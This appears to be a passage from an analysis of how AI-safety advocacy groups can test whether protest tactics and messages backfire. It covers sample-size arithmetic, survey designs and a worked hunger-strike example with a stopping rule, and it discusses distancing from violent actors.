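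Campaigners can't replace testing with general rules about what persuades people. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that left-leaning American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. An advertisement's messenger, tone, emotional appeal and use of facts did little to predict how well it worked, and some features that seemed to help in 2018 did not help in 2020.

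The same archive gives a rough idea of how often professional advertisements backfire. In 2018, the average advertisement moved votes 2.3 points toward its candidate, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If those effects followed a bell curve, about 6% of the advertisements lost votes for their candidate. The figures for 2020 imply less than 1%. Messages about extinction are less familiar than campaign advertisements and their effects may vary more, so they may backfire more often.

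### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the share who support the policy without the message, and d is the smallest change the campaign wants to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d, which statisticians call 80% power. To detect a fall from 50% to 47%, each group needs:

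2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.84 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,360 people

That makes 8,720 people in total. Detecting a fall half as large would take four times as many.

Suppose a campaign tests its message with only 400 people in each group, and the message cuts support by 3 points. The test would detect the harm about 13% of the time. Otherwise, the organisers would probably announce that they had found no significant harm. But the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, so even a measured change of zero would be compatible with a loss of up to about 7 points.

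A safer approach is to decide on the largest acceptable loss, say 3 points, and launch only if even the worst result within the margin of error is a smaller loss. The campaign then has to show that serious harm is unlikely, which a small test usually can't do. If the message has no effect, the campaign needs the same 4,360 people per group for an 80% chance of passing.

Detecting a difference between parties takes far more people. To find out whether a message lowers support by 3 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, researchers have to estimate its effect on each party and subtract one from the other, which combines the uncertainty in both estimates. They would need about 8,720 people in each of four groups (Republicans and Democrats, with and without the message), or almost 35,000 in total.

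Weighting can raise the required sample size further. Pollsters count some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer 2026 survey of 1,320 adults, meaning that the survey is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 790. The same design effect would raise the required sample from 4,360 to about 7,280.

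Asking people about the policy before they see the message works in the other direction, because it lets researchers allow for what each person already thought. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number falls to about half:

4,360 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 2,220 people per group

Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund budgeted $13,175 for about 1,600 participants in American and British message tests, which comes to $8 a person, or $4 if the 1,600 is per country. At those prices, a test with 8,720 people would cost between $36,000 and $72,000. The lab planned eight versions per test, so each version would have had at most 200 readers. A group that size is enough to detect a change of about 14 points, which is adequate for picking the best message but not for ruling out harm.

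### Measuring opinion during and after a campaign

During a campaign, organisers can poll the same people repeatedly. Animal Rising, a British animal rights group, delayed the start of the 2023 Grand National, the country's biggest horse race. Researchers surveyed 1,997 people before the race and 1,720 afterwards, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. Rogers, Özden and colleagues combined the polls with the group's records of new activists, donations and press coverage. They found mixed results, including a clear rise in the issue's salience.

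Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that, straight after the race, people who knew more about the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals, but that the link had disappeared six months later. A campaign that polled only in the first week would have concluded that the protest had backfired.

Sometimes a pollster happens to be interviewing people when an event occurs. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández) discusses when researchers can treat those who answered before the event as a control group for those who answered after it. Researchers used this method to study the riot in Barcelona. It costs little because the survey is already running, but it depends on an event happening to occur during a survey.

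Comparing survey answers from before and after an event also produces too many false alarms. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* tested this method with more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none, for example by pretending that something happened on an ordinary day. The paper reports that the usual calculations found an effect more than twice as often as the expected 5%, mainly because different kinds of people answered early and late in a survey and because opinion was already changing. An event can also affect who agrees to be interviewed. Campaigners can guard against false alarms by running placebo tests on the same survey and ignoring any change no larger than the false ones. They still could not separate the effects of events that fall on the same day, as the blockade of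 Anthropic and its share sale did.

Comparing places, like the two cities in the opening example, works better when the campaign chooses at random where to run first. It could pair 40 similar towns and toss a coin to decide which town in each pair gets its billboards first. The number of towns matters more than the number of people polled, because everyone in a town shares the same local news. This method suits advertising and canvassing, but not a protest outside one company's headquarters.

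Campaigns deal with too few officials for statistics to help much. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings with British parliamentarians. If it had randomly given half of them a blunt briefing and half a mild one, it could have detected only a gap of about 22 percentage points or more in the share who signed. Interviews are more useful if someone outside the campaign conducts them and promises anonymity, since few officials will tell advocates directly that they are a nuisance. The interviewer should ask what officials have done, such as turning down a meeting, and should also interview some who never replied to the group.

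### A worked example: a hunger strike

Suppose a group plans a 21-day hunger strike outside an AI company in San Francisco to win support for a law requiring independent safety tests. Pho describes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures, so most groups still have time to set their rules before they need them.

The group first writes down that its main measure is support for the law and that the largest drop in support it would accept is 3 points. It also lists its other measures and publishes the plan, so that nobody can change the test after seeing the results.

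Two months before the strike, the campaign runs a randomised test with three groups of 2,220 people each. One group reads real news articles about earlier hunger strikes outside Anthropic, one reads about a lawful vigil, and one reads something unrelated. Real articles are better than the campaign's own description because journalists will decide how the strike is presented to the public. At the prices above, the test would cost between $27,000 and $55,000.

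The margin of error would be about 2.1 points. If the strike articles lowered support by 0.5 points, the true effect would probably lie between −2.6 and +1.6, and the group could go ahead with the strike. If they lowered support by 1.5 points, the range would be −3.6 to +0.6. An ordinary test would show no significant harm, but the strike would still fail under the group's rule. The group should then hold the vigil instead, if the vigil passed.

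The group then recruits about 2,620 people in the San Francisco area and as many across several other cities, enough to detect a 3-point difference in how opinion changes if each person's answers have a correlation of 0.7 between rounds. It surveys them twice before announcing the strike, to check that opinion in both samples was already moving together, then on days 8 and 15 and after six months. If the strike becomes national news, people in the other cities will hear about it too, and the comparison will underestimate its effect.

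Few grassroots groups could pay for both stages. A group that can afford only one should choose the test before launch, because it is randomised and can prevent harm as well as measure it.

The stopping rule might look like this. The thresholds are illustrative.

| What the group checks | How often | What triggers a change | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The striker's health | Daily | An independent doctor advises stopping | The strike ends |
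| Safety of others | Daily | A participant threatens someone, or an imitator starts fasting without medical care | The strike ends and the group condemns threats or urges the imitator to stop |
| Allied groups' access | Weekly | Two officials cancel meetings and mention the strike | The group switches to a lawful vigil |
| Support for the law | Days 8 and 15 | It falls relative to the other cities by more than the margin of error | The group switches to a lawful vigil |
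| Press coverage | Weekly | Fewer than half of the articles state the demand | The group changes its signs and statements |

Checking the survey twice raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to as much as 10%. That is acceptable here because moving to a vigil a week early does little harm. Somebody other than the striker should apply the rule, since a person who has not eaten for two weeks and has risked their health for the protest is in a poor position to judge it.

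TechSpot reported Elliot Callender's conditions for ending his strike, which seem to have been demands on Anthropic. A striker can use such conditions to judge whether he has won, but not whether he is hurting his cause.

The group should use the six-month survey to decide whether to repeat the tactic, because the Grand National results suggest that early losses can fade. But a loss that fades in six months could still matter if lawmakers vote on the bill in the third month.

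### What opinion tests cannot detect

Opinion tests would have missed some of the most important reactions to past campaigns. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although a clear majority of Californians supported it. These tests also can't predict how many lobbyists a company will hire, because that depends on what the law would cost the company, not on public opinion. Lobbying records, donations and draft bills reveal more of these reactions, but only after opponents have started to act.

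A campaign's effect on the capability race is even harder to test, because the people who matter are a few hundred executives, investors and defence officials, who have little reason to fill in a survey or answer it honestly. A group could show its leaflet to some former officials and investors and ask what they would do if they believed it. If several said they would fund a national AI programme, that would suggest the leaflet might encourage the race, although their answers could not show what serving officials would do.

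### What to do about harm

A group harmed by another group's tactics can publicly distance itself from them, and one experiment suggests that this works. In *They're going too far*, 1,407 Austrian adults read about two climate groups. The first used either moderate or radical tactics. The second was always moderate, and it either endorsed the first group's actions or distanced itself from them. The table shows average support for the second group (higher is better).

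| | It endorsed the first group | It distanced itself |
|---|---|---|
| First group was moderate | 3.84 | 3.72 |
| First group was radical | 3.96 | 4.60 |

The moderate group gained clearly only when it distanced itself from radicals, which made it look less radical and led people to identify with it more. Distancing itself from a peaceful group did not help and made the moderate group seem less warm. PauseAI would therefore gain little by criticising every other AI group as a precaution.

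The experiment didn't test what happens when the moderate group stays silent, so it can't show whether distancing is better. Participants were also shown the moderate group's statement, whereas many people who hear about an attack never see the condemnations. PauseAI's statement and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) both condemned the firebombing, but neither organisation seems to have measured whether its statement changed anyone's mind.

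Expelling people doesn't help a campaign as quickly as one might expect. PauseAI US and later Stop AI both removed Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, and Stop AI warned the police about Kirchner, but Fortune still presented the two groups together after the attack. Both groups could at least show reporters a record of what they had done, which is a good reason to act before a crisis.

If the demand is the problem, making it more specific may help. In focus groups by Engagious, conservatives accepted specific rules, such as government testing of AI systems, more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that officials would enforce the rules competently, so naming an enforcer in the proposal might reassure them. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. That is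 more support than national polls would suggest, but the participants were few and had just heard a persuasive script, so they are weak evidence about Republicans in general.

There is less evidence that changing the messenger helps. Conservatives became more receptive when Engagious replaced warnings by AI company heads with the Hugging Face incident, but this changed the argument as well as the messenger. In the campaign advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied, the type of messenger was a poor predictor of success. A new spokesperson is easy to try, but a campaign should not expect one to make up for a message that people dislike.

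A campaign that makes a correction should test the new version against both the old one and a control group, changing one thing at a time.
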